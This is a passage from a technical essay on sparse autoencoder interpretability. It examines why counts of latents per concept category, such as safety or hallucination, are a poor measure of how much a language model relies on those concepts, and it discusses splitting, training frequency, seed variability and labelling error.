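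An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both the "dog" and "labrador" latents unchanged. It can split "dog" into breeds, or it can turn the general latent into "dogs other than labradors", which is called absorption. Either can happen even if the model constantly uses a general concept of a dog. Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that models lack hierarchies of concepts. Dorrell also found no violations of the condition among about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 dictionary, which suggests that real dictionaries meet it.

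Splitting can also continue until the dictionary is extremely large. If an activation is a sum of two latents, replacing them with a single latent in the activation's direction would lower the penalty. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can give every activation in the training data its own latent, although activations that lie in the same direction from a common starting point can share one. A category's count would then depend largely on how many different examples of it the analyst put in the training text.

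Real dictionaries are far from that limit, and Dorrell's results apply to an idealized SAE with the standard penalty. But the results show that we can't infer how many concepts a model has in a category from the number of latents there. At most, splitting shows that the activations contain a distinction, and a model can represent a distinction without relying on it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an SAE can score well on common evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several latents.

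### Can a different design steady the count?

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, to keep general latents in large dictionaries. Its training objective adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\sum_{m} \|h - \hat{h}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction that uses only the first $m$ latents. In their main experiment on Gemma-2-2B, $m$ took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to rebuild the activation without help from the rest. If a general latent among them stopped activating on "Lily", the error of the smallest dictionary would rise, even if a later latent covered that name.

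The design reduced splitting and absorption. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter, while a standard SAE of the same size needed three. Its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70 percent instead of 72 percent.

This makes general latents more stable, but it doesn't fix the category count, because the narrower latents are still in the dictionary. In a Matryoshka SAE trained on a small model of children's stories, a latent for female names kept activating on "Lily" and "Sue", even though each name also had its own latent. All three would count toward the same category, and a larger dictionary could add latents for more names.

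An analyst could count only the first 2,048 latents, which would at least exclude most of the narrow ones. But the analyst also chooses the size of that inner dictionary, and *Feature Hedging* shows that hedging is worse in small inner dictionaries. It proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight in training, so that hedging and absorption partly cancel out. In a toy example with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. In Gemma-2-2B, reduced weights improved several measures, but the researchers don't expect a single set of weights to work for every concept.

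### Why uneven splitting matters for comparisons

Suppose ablating a single base64 latent lowers a model's accuracy on base64 text by 6 percentage points. In a larger dictionary, this latent splits into three that each cover a third of the tokens and are never active together. Ablating any one of them lowers accuracy on the same text by 2 points. The number of latents $N$ has tripled and the mean effect $r$ has fallen to a third, but the effect $R$ of ablating the whole category is still 6 points. More generally, a clean split into $s$ equal parts multiplies $N$ by $s$, divides $r$ by $s$, and leaves $R$ unchanged.

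If every category split by the same factor, rankings and category shares would stay the same. But the factor can differ even between very similar concepts. The researchers saw no split for "starts with N" in the dictionary where "starts with L" had split in two. They tested this by training a classifier to recognize each letter from a few latents. Adding a second latent clearly improved the classifier for L but hardly changed it for N. In another example, according to the discussion under Bussmann and Leask's write-up, the 768-latent dictionary had a single weekday latent, while the 49,152-latent dictionary had latents for individual days.

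These experiments didn't include counts of the latents in each labelled category at several dictionary sizes, so we can't use them to work out how much the factor differs between, say, safety and coding. But even modest differences can reverse a ranking. If category A has 12 latents and category B has 10, and splitting in a larger dictionary multiplies A's count by 1.2 and B's by 1.6, the counts become about 14 and 16.

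Boughorbel and colleagues used the same dictionary size for both models, so size can't explain the difference in counts. But a concept may still split into more latents in one dictionary than in the other, because each dictionary learns from different activations. The four hallucination latents in the original Gemma model's dictionary could together represent the same concept that a single latent represents in the SimPO version's.

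## Do frequent concepts get more latents, and do frequent latents matter more?

One concept may get more latents than another because it occurs more often in the dictionary's training text. If frequent concepts also had more influence on what the model writes, the number of latents in a category could still track reliance, because both would rise with frequency.

### How training divides up the latents

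Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat dictionary training as a budget problem. Suppose concept $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of activations, and the dictionary gives it $n_i$ of its $M$ latents. Let $L_i(n_i)$ be the average training loss (reconstruction error plus penalty) that the concept causes when it is present. Training then amounts to choosing the $n_i$ that minimise

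$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = M$$

The loss splits into one term per concept only if each latent is inactive whenever its own concept is absent, its decoder direction lies within the space that concept occupies, and different concepts occupy perpendicular spaces. Michaud and colleagues make these strong assumptions for convenience and acknowledge that absorption and overlapping concepts violate them in practice.

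In the simplest case, every concept is either fully present or absent, and one latent can reconstruct it perfectly. Whenever a concept occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and only the penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. The first latent for a concept that occurs with probability $p_i$ therefore lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and further latents for that concept don't lower it any more. The best dictionary of $M$ latents has one for each of the $M$ most frequent concepts, so the number of latents in a category is the number of its concepts that are among those $M$.

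Other concepts vary continuously, as colors and dates do. Extra latents can keep reducing the loss for such a concept, because each one covers a smaller part of the range. Suppose the loss falls as a power of the number of latents:

$$L_i(n_i) = c_i\, n_i^{-\beta}$$

Extra latents stop helping sooner when $\beta$ is larger. Michaud and colleagues use the same curve $n^{-\beta}$ for every concept, without the scale factor $c_i$, which is added here for illustration. $c_i$ is large for a concept that takes up a large part of the activation, because reconstructing that concept badly increases the loss more.

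At the best division, moving a latent from one concept to another can't lower the total loss. One more latent must therefore save the same amount, $\mu$, wherever it goes:

$$\beta\, p_i c_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \mu$$

Solving for $n_i$ gives

$$n_i \propto (p_i c_i)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

With $\beta = 1$ the exponent is one half, so a concept that is 100 times as frequent as another gets 10 times as many latents. With $\beta = 0.05$ it gets about 80 times as many, and for very large $\beta$ the two concepts get nearly equal numbers.

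No term in this formula represents the model's output. Two concepts with the same $p_i$ and $c_i$ get the same number of latents, even if only one of them affects the model's answer. But the number does depend on the text. If refusals became twice as common in the web text and chat logs that Boughorbel and colleagues used, the formula with $\beta = 1$ would give them about 40 percent more latents, even though the model hadn't changed.

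There could still be an indirect link to the output, because a model may devote a larger part of its activations to the information it uses, which would raise $c_i$. Reconstruction error is also related to behavior. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced a model's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse its predictions became. Among dictionaries of different sizes with the same number of active latents, those with lower reconstruction error reliably did less damage to the predictions.

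But that result is about whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show that latents go to the concepts that matter most. Even large dictionaries lose a good deal of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its computing power.

### Can one concept take most of the dictionary?

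In the budget model, almost all latents can go to a single concept. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary size $M$. If $\beta$ is smaller, latents concentrate on the most frequent concepts, and the number of concepts covered grows only as $M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most frequent concept was continuous. The dictionary covered 3 million concepts, so about 97 million latents went to the continuous one.

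They don't determine whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows the true $\alpha$ or $\beta$. In artificial data, a concept shaped like the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions could use at least 10,000 latents, with a measured $\beta$ of about 0.05. But when the concept also varied in strength, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension.

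If a very large number of latents represented one concept, their decoder directions should be nearly identical. Dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B have few nearly identical pairs. Some have between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined, all of those neighbors had stopped activating. So it looks unlikely that these dictionaries have that many latents for one concept, but a frequent concept can still get several times as many latents as a rare one.

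The number of latents allowed to be active at once also affects how a dictionary covers a continuous concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tested this on artificial data made from known continuous concepts. When few latents could be active, the dictionary split each concept across unrelated groups of latents. An analyst who labelled those latents one by one might not recognize them as parts of one concept.

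Real models contain at least one signal that takes many latents to represent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten language models. In each model's middle layers, one direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations, because a few values at a few tokens are enormous. Each model's dictionary used between 38 and 106 latents together to reconstruct this direction.

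That number depends heavily on how the dictionary is trained, even when the language model stays the same. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added a penalty on activation strength to a dictionary design that normally has none. The number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to 1,307, while the reconstruction error hardly changed. In another experiment, they started training with one latent already aligned with the direction. The median number of latents representing that direction then fell from 65 to one, although reconstruction of everything else got somewhat worse.

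### What large dictionaries leave out

In the yes-or-no case, concepts above a certain frequency should have a latent and rarer ones should not, with the cut-off falling as the dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues found a pattern close to this in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents on the last token, and had the model label them. A person then judged whether any label singled out the concept.

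"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested this pattern on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. In all four, common concepts almost always had a latent and very rare ones did not. The chance of having one passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents that were ever active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million active latents, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence per 12 million tokens. The paper estimates that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active latents.

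This probably explains why the largest dictionary lacked latents for many of the London boroughs that the model could name. The experiment can't show whether the cut-off depends on how rare a concept is in the dictionaries' training text or in Claude's, because the two were much alike.

There is less evidence on whether frequent concepts get more latents than on whether they get one at all. Templeton and colleagues mention that a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, as the number of latents in use grew from about 1 million to 2.7 million and then 12 million. This is roughly what we would expect in the power-law case, whereas in the yes-or-no case we would expect one latent throughout. But it is only one example, chosen to illustrate feature splitting.

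SAEs trained on image models can also lack latents for rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a search for a latent that represents purple underparts in a collection of bird photos. None of the four images retrieved for the best match showed a bird with purple underparts. The paper attributes this to the collection having too few photos of such birds for the SAE to learn a matching latent.

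A frequency cut-off is awkward for safety categories. Requests for help with a biological weapon are rare in ordinary web text, so a dictionary might have few or no latents for them, even if the model depends completely on the mechanism it uses to handle them. Descriptions of cooking are common and might get hundreds of latents.

### Training a dictionary on the model's output

A dictionary doesn't have to ignore the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the training objective to include it. During training, they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers. They then minimised

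$$D_{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_j a_j$$

where $y$ is the model's original prediction and $\hat{y}$ is its prediction with the reconstruction in place. $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. A dictionary trained this way is called an end-to-end SAE.

An end-to-end SAE might produce the right prediction through computations in later layers that the model doesn't normally use. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third kind of dictionary, which must also keep the activations in later layers close to the originals. They compared three dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small. All three started with 46,080 latents and preserved the model's predictions about equally well after training.

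| Objective (plus penalty) | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct this layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard dictionary used 26,000 latents where 15,000 were enough. Its decoder directions were more tightly clustered than those of the other two dictionaries, which suggests more splitting. Braun and colleagues conclude that standard SAEs capture structure in the dataset that contributes little to the model's predictions. In one case, the standard dictionary accurately reconstructed a direction with little functional importance, while the version in the last row of the table did not.

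Part of a difference in totals can come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rather than from the objective. Raising the learning rate reduces the number of latents in use for all three kinds, and up to a point this does little harm.

A category count from an end-to-end dictionary should be closer to reliance than a count from a standard dictionary, but it still wouldn't measure reliance. If the budget argument carries over, $c_i$ becomes the damage to the model's predictions when the dictionary leaves a concept out. Concepts with no effect on the output would then get no latents. But the formula would still include $p_i$ and the exponent. With $\beta = 1$, a concept whose omission did 100 times as much damage would get only 10 times as many latents.

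End-to-end training also took 2 to 3.5 times as long. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes a faster method, which trains a standard SAE and then briefly continues training it on reconstruction and output together. The gains were slightly larger than those of full end-to-end training. But because the method starts from a trained standard SAE, it may leave much of the original division of latents in place.

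### Do frequent latents have larger effects?

The number of latents could still indicate reliance if latents that activate often also have larger effects. Because decoder directions have length one, the size of an ablation equals the latent's activation. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) found that this size rises with activation frequency in Gemma-2-2B. The median was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and about four times as large, 14.76, for the most frequent tenth.

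Accounting for the size of an intervention can change which latents appear to matter more. Noël compared the rarest tenth of latents in a trained dictionary with latents of matching frequency in a random, untrained one. Noël measured each latent's effect as the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after ablation. The trained latents typically had 0.683 times the effect of the random ones, but 1.687 times the effect after Noël divided each effect by the size of the intervention. The groups had only 40 and 35 latents, but both 95 percent confidence intervals exclude 1.

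Together, the two ratios suggest that the interventions in the random dictionary were roughly two and a half times as large. Dividing by size may not fully correct for this, because KL divergence grows with about the square of the change when changes are small. A larger intervention would then still produce more divergence per unit of size. A fuller correction would favor the trained latents even more in this comparison.

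Once Noël controlled for size, activation frequency no longer predicted effect in either dictionary. The frequent latents seem to have larger effects because they are more strongly active, not because the model is more sensitive to their directions.

Noël recommends reporting effect per unit of intervention. Whether that is the right number depends on the question. The average effect of a latent on a set of inputs is roughly a product of three things:

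$$r_j \approx f_j \times \bar{a}_j \times s_j$$

where $f_j$ is the fraction of tokens on which the latent is active, $\bar{a}_j$ is its average strength when active, and $s_j$ is the effect per unit removed. The raw effect $r_j$ answers how much the latent matters in use. The effect per unit, $s_j$, answers how sensitive the model is to a push in that direction.

Suppose one latent has a strength of 15 when active and an effect of 0.02 per unit, while another has a strength of 4 and an effect of 0.05 per unit. The model is more sensitive to the second, but removing the first does more damage where it is active (a raw effect of 0.30, against 0.20 for the second). Reliance should be measured by the raw effect, because it depends on the size of the contribution removed. Effect per unit is better for comparing directions, such as those of a trained and a random dictionary.

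The product is also the best reason to expect counts to track reliance. Frequent concepts tend to get more latents, and frequency raises the average raw effect over ordinary text. If sensitivity were similar everywhere, the model would tend to rely more on categories with more latents across ordinary text, although the counts would understate the differences in reliance.

But that link weakens when the behavior is rare. A refusal latent may be active on almost every prompt that asks for dangerous help, even if such prompts are rare in the web text, but the number of latents a concept gets depends on how common it is in that text. The link also doesn't help compare two related models. If both dictionaries learn from the same text, concepts are about equally frequent for both, so we can't use frequency to tell which model relies on a category more.

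Sensitivity can also differ greatly between latents that are equally frequent and equally strong. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* ablated the latents it had identified for each of several tasks and compared the damage with that from ablating 20 random control sets, matched for number of latents, activation frequency and average strength. Ablating the task latents reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points and by more than the controls could account for.

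Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a theoretical reason why no amount of activation data can settle whether frequent latents matter more. Ordinary prompts show how the output changes as activations vary naturally, but an ablation can push activations in a direction in which they never vary on those prompts. Two models could therefore behave identically on every observed prompt and still respond differently to the ablation. The argument applies to any statistic computed from observed activations and outputs, including activation frequency.

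Guo and colleagues ranked latents for Gemma-2-9B by how closely their activations tracked the model's answers. When the model completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey, ablating the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though that intervention was a quarter of the size. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the wider pattern is similar. For ablations that had any effect, predictions from the model's gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes in an activation) got the direction right in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for predictions from a simple statistical fit to the activations.

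The dictionary can create large ablation effects of its own. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, the latents that jointly rebuild the dominant direction were about 1 percent of those in use, but they had between 2 and 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation effect. When they removed only the part of each top-ranked latent that lay outside the dominant direction, in four models, they reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage. Their explanation is that other latents normally cancel those parts out, and ablating one latent alone breaks the cancellation.

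### Latents that are active much of the time

Researchers call a latent dense if it is active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and they long suspected that dense latents were a flaw in SAE training. To test this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of the dense latents from Gemma-2-2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*). The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so dense latents do seem to reflect something in the model.

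Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. Since a latent's activation can't be negative, the dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. A count of latents therefore includes two for a single quantity in the model.

How often a latent is active is a poor guide to its influence, even among dense latents (those that are active often) of the same kind. Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latents. Some track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that start with a particular letter. Another group lies in directions that have little direct influence on which word the model predicts. Ablating some latents in this group considerably changed how spread out the model's predictions were, while ablating others had a negligible effect.

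Dense latents are also hard to categorize. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them. One group seems to mark the current topic, so its meaning changes from text to text. A pair of these latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To check this, they strengthened one latent of a pair while the model was writing, then had another language model judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge found the answer unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other documents. A pipeline that labels a latent from its strongest examples across many documents would give such a latent a misleading category or none, even though the latent can change what the model writes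 about.

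## Would another training run or another labeller give the same count?

Two research groups could study the same model, with dictionaries of the same size trained on the same text, and still get different category counts. Their training runs start from different random numbers, and they may use different SAE designs and labellers. If these factors change a count by as much as the reported differences between models, those differences are weak evidence about the models.

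### Retraining the same dictionary

An SAE's weights start as random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested how much the seed matters by training SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same text in the same order, and changing only the seed.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 50 in one dictionary needn't correspond to latent 50 in another. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent with exactly one in the other dictionary, making the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

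Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30 percent. An earlier report by the research group EleutherAI gave 53 percent for what looks like the same Pythia set-up, so the exact share seems sensitive to details.

The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so most of the unshared latents were far from a match. One latent activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and activated on single characters inside longer words. Even with nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

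These experiments compare individual latents, though, and a count could be steadier than its members. Two opinion polls can interview different people and still get similar percentages. For a rough estimate, suppose a fraction $q$ of a category's $n$ latents reappears in every run, and each run draws the rest independently at random. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about

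$$\sqrt{2(1-q)n}$$

With $q = 0.3$, that is 37 for a category of 1,000 latents, or less than 4 percent. It is 5 for a category of 18 and 2.4 for a category of 4. On this estimate, retraining a dictionary on the same model could easily produce differences as large as those Boughorbel and colleagues found between two models (18 safety latents against 19, and 4 hallucination latents against 1).

The estimate uses $q$ from an ordinary SAE of similar size because Paulo and Belrose didn't test crosscoders. It also treats latents as independent, as the significance tests on those counts do, so it probably understates the variation.

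### Why small dictionaries agree more

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, got a very different result with a dictionary of only 15 latents. To sort the steps a model writes out while reasoning, they trained the SAE on the average activation of each sentence. When they retrained it with five seeds and compared every pair of runs, 93.3 percent of latents matched on average, with a mean similarity of 0.886.

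Each latent in a dictionary of 15 has to capture a major pattern in the data, and few sets of 15 patterns will work about equally well. A large dictionary also divides up finer details, often in many ways that are almost equally good. For example, if a model represents colors as a wheel, 100 latents could cover the wheel starting from any shade with almost the same error. The general reason, according to EleutherAI's report, is that the training objective has many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve. The seed affects which one training reaches.

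Large dictionaries also contain many rare latents. Paulo and Belrose found that the least active latents tended to have no counterpart in any other run, while the most active ones had a counterpart in all of them. But a good number of unmatched latents were more active than typical shared ones.

EleutherAI's earlier report suggested that absorption might explain the disagreement, with different runs absorbing different cases. Paulo and Belrose later found evidence that absorption isn't the main cause. It gets worse with longer training and with fewer active latents per token, but both made the runs agree more. SAEs trained with a penalty on activity also agreed more across seeds than those that keep only the $K$ largest activations. Earlier studies of small dictionaries trained with the penalty found that more than 90 percent of latents were shared.

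A small dictionary makes the latents repeatable, but researchers choose how many there are. Venhoff and colleagues tried sizes from 5 to 50, scored how clear and distinct the resulting categories were, and chose between 5 and 15 latents for each model. Retraining a dictionary with 15 latents finds nearly the same 15 kinds of reasoning step, but the count stays the same because the size is fixed.

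### Small changes in the text

Some counts include only the latents that are active on a chosen set of texts, as Kabir's count of political latents did. Such a count can change with the wording of the texts even when the model and dictionary stay the same. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) built 200 series of sentences like "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", with up to five adjectives, and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

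Adding adjectives to a noun, such as "yellow" to "shovel", typically switched off between 20 and 60 percent of the noun's latents, and more adjectives switched off more of them. If latents worked like a list of properties, "yellow" would add some latents and leave those for "shovel" alone. Many of the latents that switched off had been active on the noun in earlier layers. About 80 percent of those now had a value near zero just before the step that decides whether a latent is active, so the adjective hadn't strongly suppressed them.

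New latents can activate at the same time, so the total might change less than the set of latents being counted. Averaging over many texts, as Kabir did with 126 statements, should also help keep the count stable. But a count based on a handful of prompts could change if they were reworded, even with the same meaning.

### Two families of dictionaries

Many researchers download dictionaries that others have trained, and these come in families that differ in design and training method. Single-token latents, which activate on one word and its variants, such as "cat" and "Cat", are much more common in some families than in others. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found them to be 46 times as prevalent in the GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B as in the LlamaScope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B.

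Cho and colleagues warn that this gap can't be attributed to the SAE family alone, because the language models, their tokenizers, the training data, the dictionary size and the training recipe also differ. They base their conclusions about families on ablations within the same model.

The 46-fold gap is also based on very few latents. In the paper, prevalence is the number of single-token latents divided by the size of one layer's dictionary. Gemma has 16,384 latents per layer, so its published 0.14 percent works out to about 23 latents. Llama has 32,768 per layer, so a prevalence 46 times lower works out to one latent. The counts differ by a factor of 23, and the gap in prevalence is twice that because Llama's dictionaries are twice as large.

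The low Llama count depends heavily on the detection method. The main method uses each latent's 20 strongest activations and requires, among other things, that the second strongest be at least 30 percent below the strongest. A conversion after training changed the distribution of activations in the LlamaScope dictionaries, so almost no latent passed. Cho and colleagues also used a method that doesn't depend on activations and instead compares each decoder direction with the vectors the model uses for its input tokens. With it, they found 2,872 single-token latents in the same Llama dictionaries, and all of them activated on their expected token at least once in a test. This method can't select more than 1 percent of a layer, so it doesn't give the true gap between the families either.

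Fixed thresholds cause a related problem when dictionaries differ in size. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for latents that strongly direct attention, the process by which a model moves information between tokens. By their main criterion, 53.82 percent of latents qualified in Gemma-2-9B but 9.75 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, whose dictionary was twice as large.

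One of their proposed explanations is that a larger dictionary dilutes the score of each latent. Suppose a direction $x$ has a certain role in attention and a small dictionary has one latent for it, with score $s$. A larger dictionary might represent it with two latents instead:

$$x = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)x$$

Their scores are then $\alpha s$ and $(1-\alpha)s$. If the threshold is $0.8s$ and $\alpha$ is one half, the count falls from one to zero, although the two latents together have the same effect as the original one.

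Liu and Deng simplify by letting the decoder vectors shrink. If the vectors must have length one, two perpendicular directions with equal scores can still combine to make $x$, and each scores $s/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71s$. This dilutes the score less, but neither latent passes. Splitting can therefore lower the number of latents that pass a test while raising the number with a given label. Liu and Deng didn't test this explanation on its own, and they note that differences between the models may also contribute.

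Changing the threshold can reverse a comparison between models. In another experiment, Liu and Deng classified latents as "semantic" if the tokens they were most closely tied to formed a coherent group. When they matched latents to input tokens using the most lenient thresholds, 48.8 percent of Gemma-2-2B's latents and 12.5 percent of Llama's were semantic. With the strictest thresholds, Llama had the larger share, at 3.2 percent to Gemma's 2.7 percent.

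### How many interpretable latents does an untrained network have?

A count of interpretable latents is easier to judge against a baseline, such as the count for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They had a language model label a sample of 100 latents per SAE, then tested whether the labels could predict which tokens activated each latent.

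In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, but in the smallest models they scored worse for random networks. Scores fell to roughly chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

That control suggests how a random network can have interpretable latents. The word "Tuesday" normally enters the network as the same vector each time, and random layers can preserve enough of that regularity for an SAE to find a "Tuesday" latent. Latents in the random networks did tend to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers, which fits the idea that training produces more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, but they argue that good label scores can't establish it.

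Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the dictionary random. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The labels for this dictionary averaged 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for a normal one. In a stricter version with fixed random encoder weights, about 30 percent of latents still scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

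The first version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction that training favors, which is high in a space with thousands of dimensions. The encoder could also learn when each latent should activate. The harsher version is better evidence that partly random dictionaries can yield interpretable latents, though most of its latents scored poorly.

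Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents on them. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them frequent, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. All four had the correct number of latents but missed most of the features.

A count of interpretable latents thus partly reflects how many simple patterns the text contains. A randomly initialized network can have latents for French words, but it can't write French or recognize a dangerous request, so it doesn't rely on those latents for any useful behavior. In the identity $R = N \times r + I$, $N$ is positive and $R$ is zero.

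This baseline probably varies by category. A random network could have many latents for numbers or French words, but it has no mechanism for detecting its own hallucinations. Some of its latents might still get a safety label, such as one that responds only to the word "illegal". Neither group sorted its latents into such categories, so we don't know how much of a typical safety count a random network would reproduce.

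### Errors in the labels

Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from a latent's strongest examples miss much of its weaker activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) similarly reports that labels scored significantly lower on random fragments of text than on a mix that included the strongest examples. The latents' labels still scored higher than labels for other kinds of unit, including neurons in some comparisons.

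Activating texts also can't show where a latent fails to activate. A latent whose examples are all harmful requests may still fail to activate on most harmful requests. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and had the model write 10 similar ones. They call the fraction of new texts that activated the latent its sensitivity.

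In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Differences between the new texts and the original examples don't seem to explain these failures. People rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it.

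About 6 percent of the well-labelled latents had poor sensitivity. But the researchers had already excluded latents that were rarely active or that needed a longer stretch of text, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. A "harmful requests" latent counts the same whether it activates on all such requests or a fifth of them.

Even an accurate label may leave a latent's category unclear, as with the Einstein latent. If one labeller puts latents for refusing requests in French under safety and another puts them under languages, their counts for both categories will differ even though both labellers understood the latents correctly.

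Small categories are especially sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose a model has 112 labelled latents in 30 categories, as the original Gemma model did, and one category truly has 5. If a labeller puts each latent in the wrong category 10 percent of the time, and the errors are spread evenly over the other 29 categories, the category loses 0.5 latents on average and gains about 0.4. The labeller's average count would be close to 5, but any single count would be wrong about half the time.

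If a second model has the same composition and its labels have the same error rate, the two counts will differ by 2 or more in about one in five comparisons. One count might be 4 and the other 6, which a paper could report as a 50 percent increase.

The error is much larger if the labeller instead answers a yes-or-no question about each latent, such as "Is this related to hallucination?" A labeller with a 10 percent error rate finds, on average, 4.5 of the 5 true members but also accepts 10.7 of the other 107 latents. The expected count is about 15, three times the true number, and most of the latents counted don't belong in the category.

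Error rates like this are plausible. Liu and Deng had a language model judge whether the top tokens of a latent shared one meaning, and compared its answers with their own classification. The two agreed in about 90 to 94 percent of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.83 (1 is perfect). But they tested only latents that clearly passed or clearly failed all their criteria, so agreement on borderline cases would probably be lower. Of the labels for Venhoff and colleagues' 15 broad categories, 14 matched one written by a person.

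Errors partly cancel if the same labeller makes the same mistakes for both models. That is a good reason to use identical prompts and to hide which model a latent came from, but these steps don't remove the random errors in the examples above.

### Would it help to count neurons instead?

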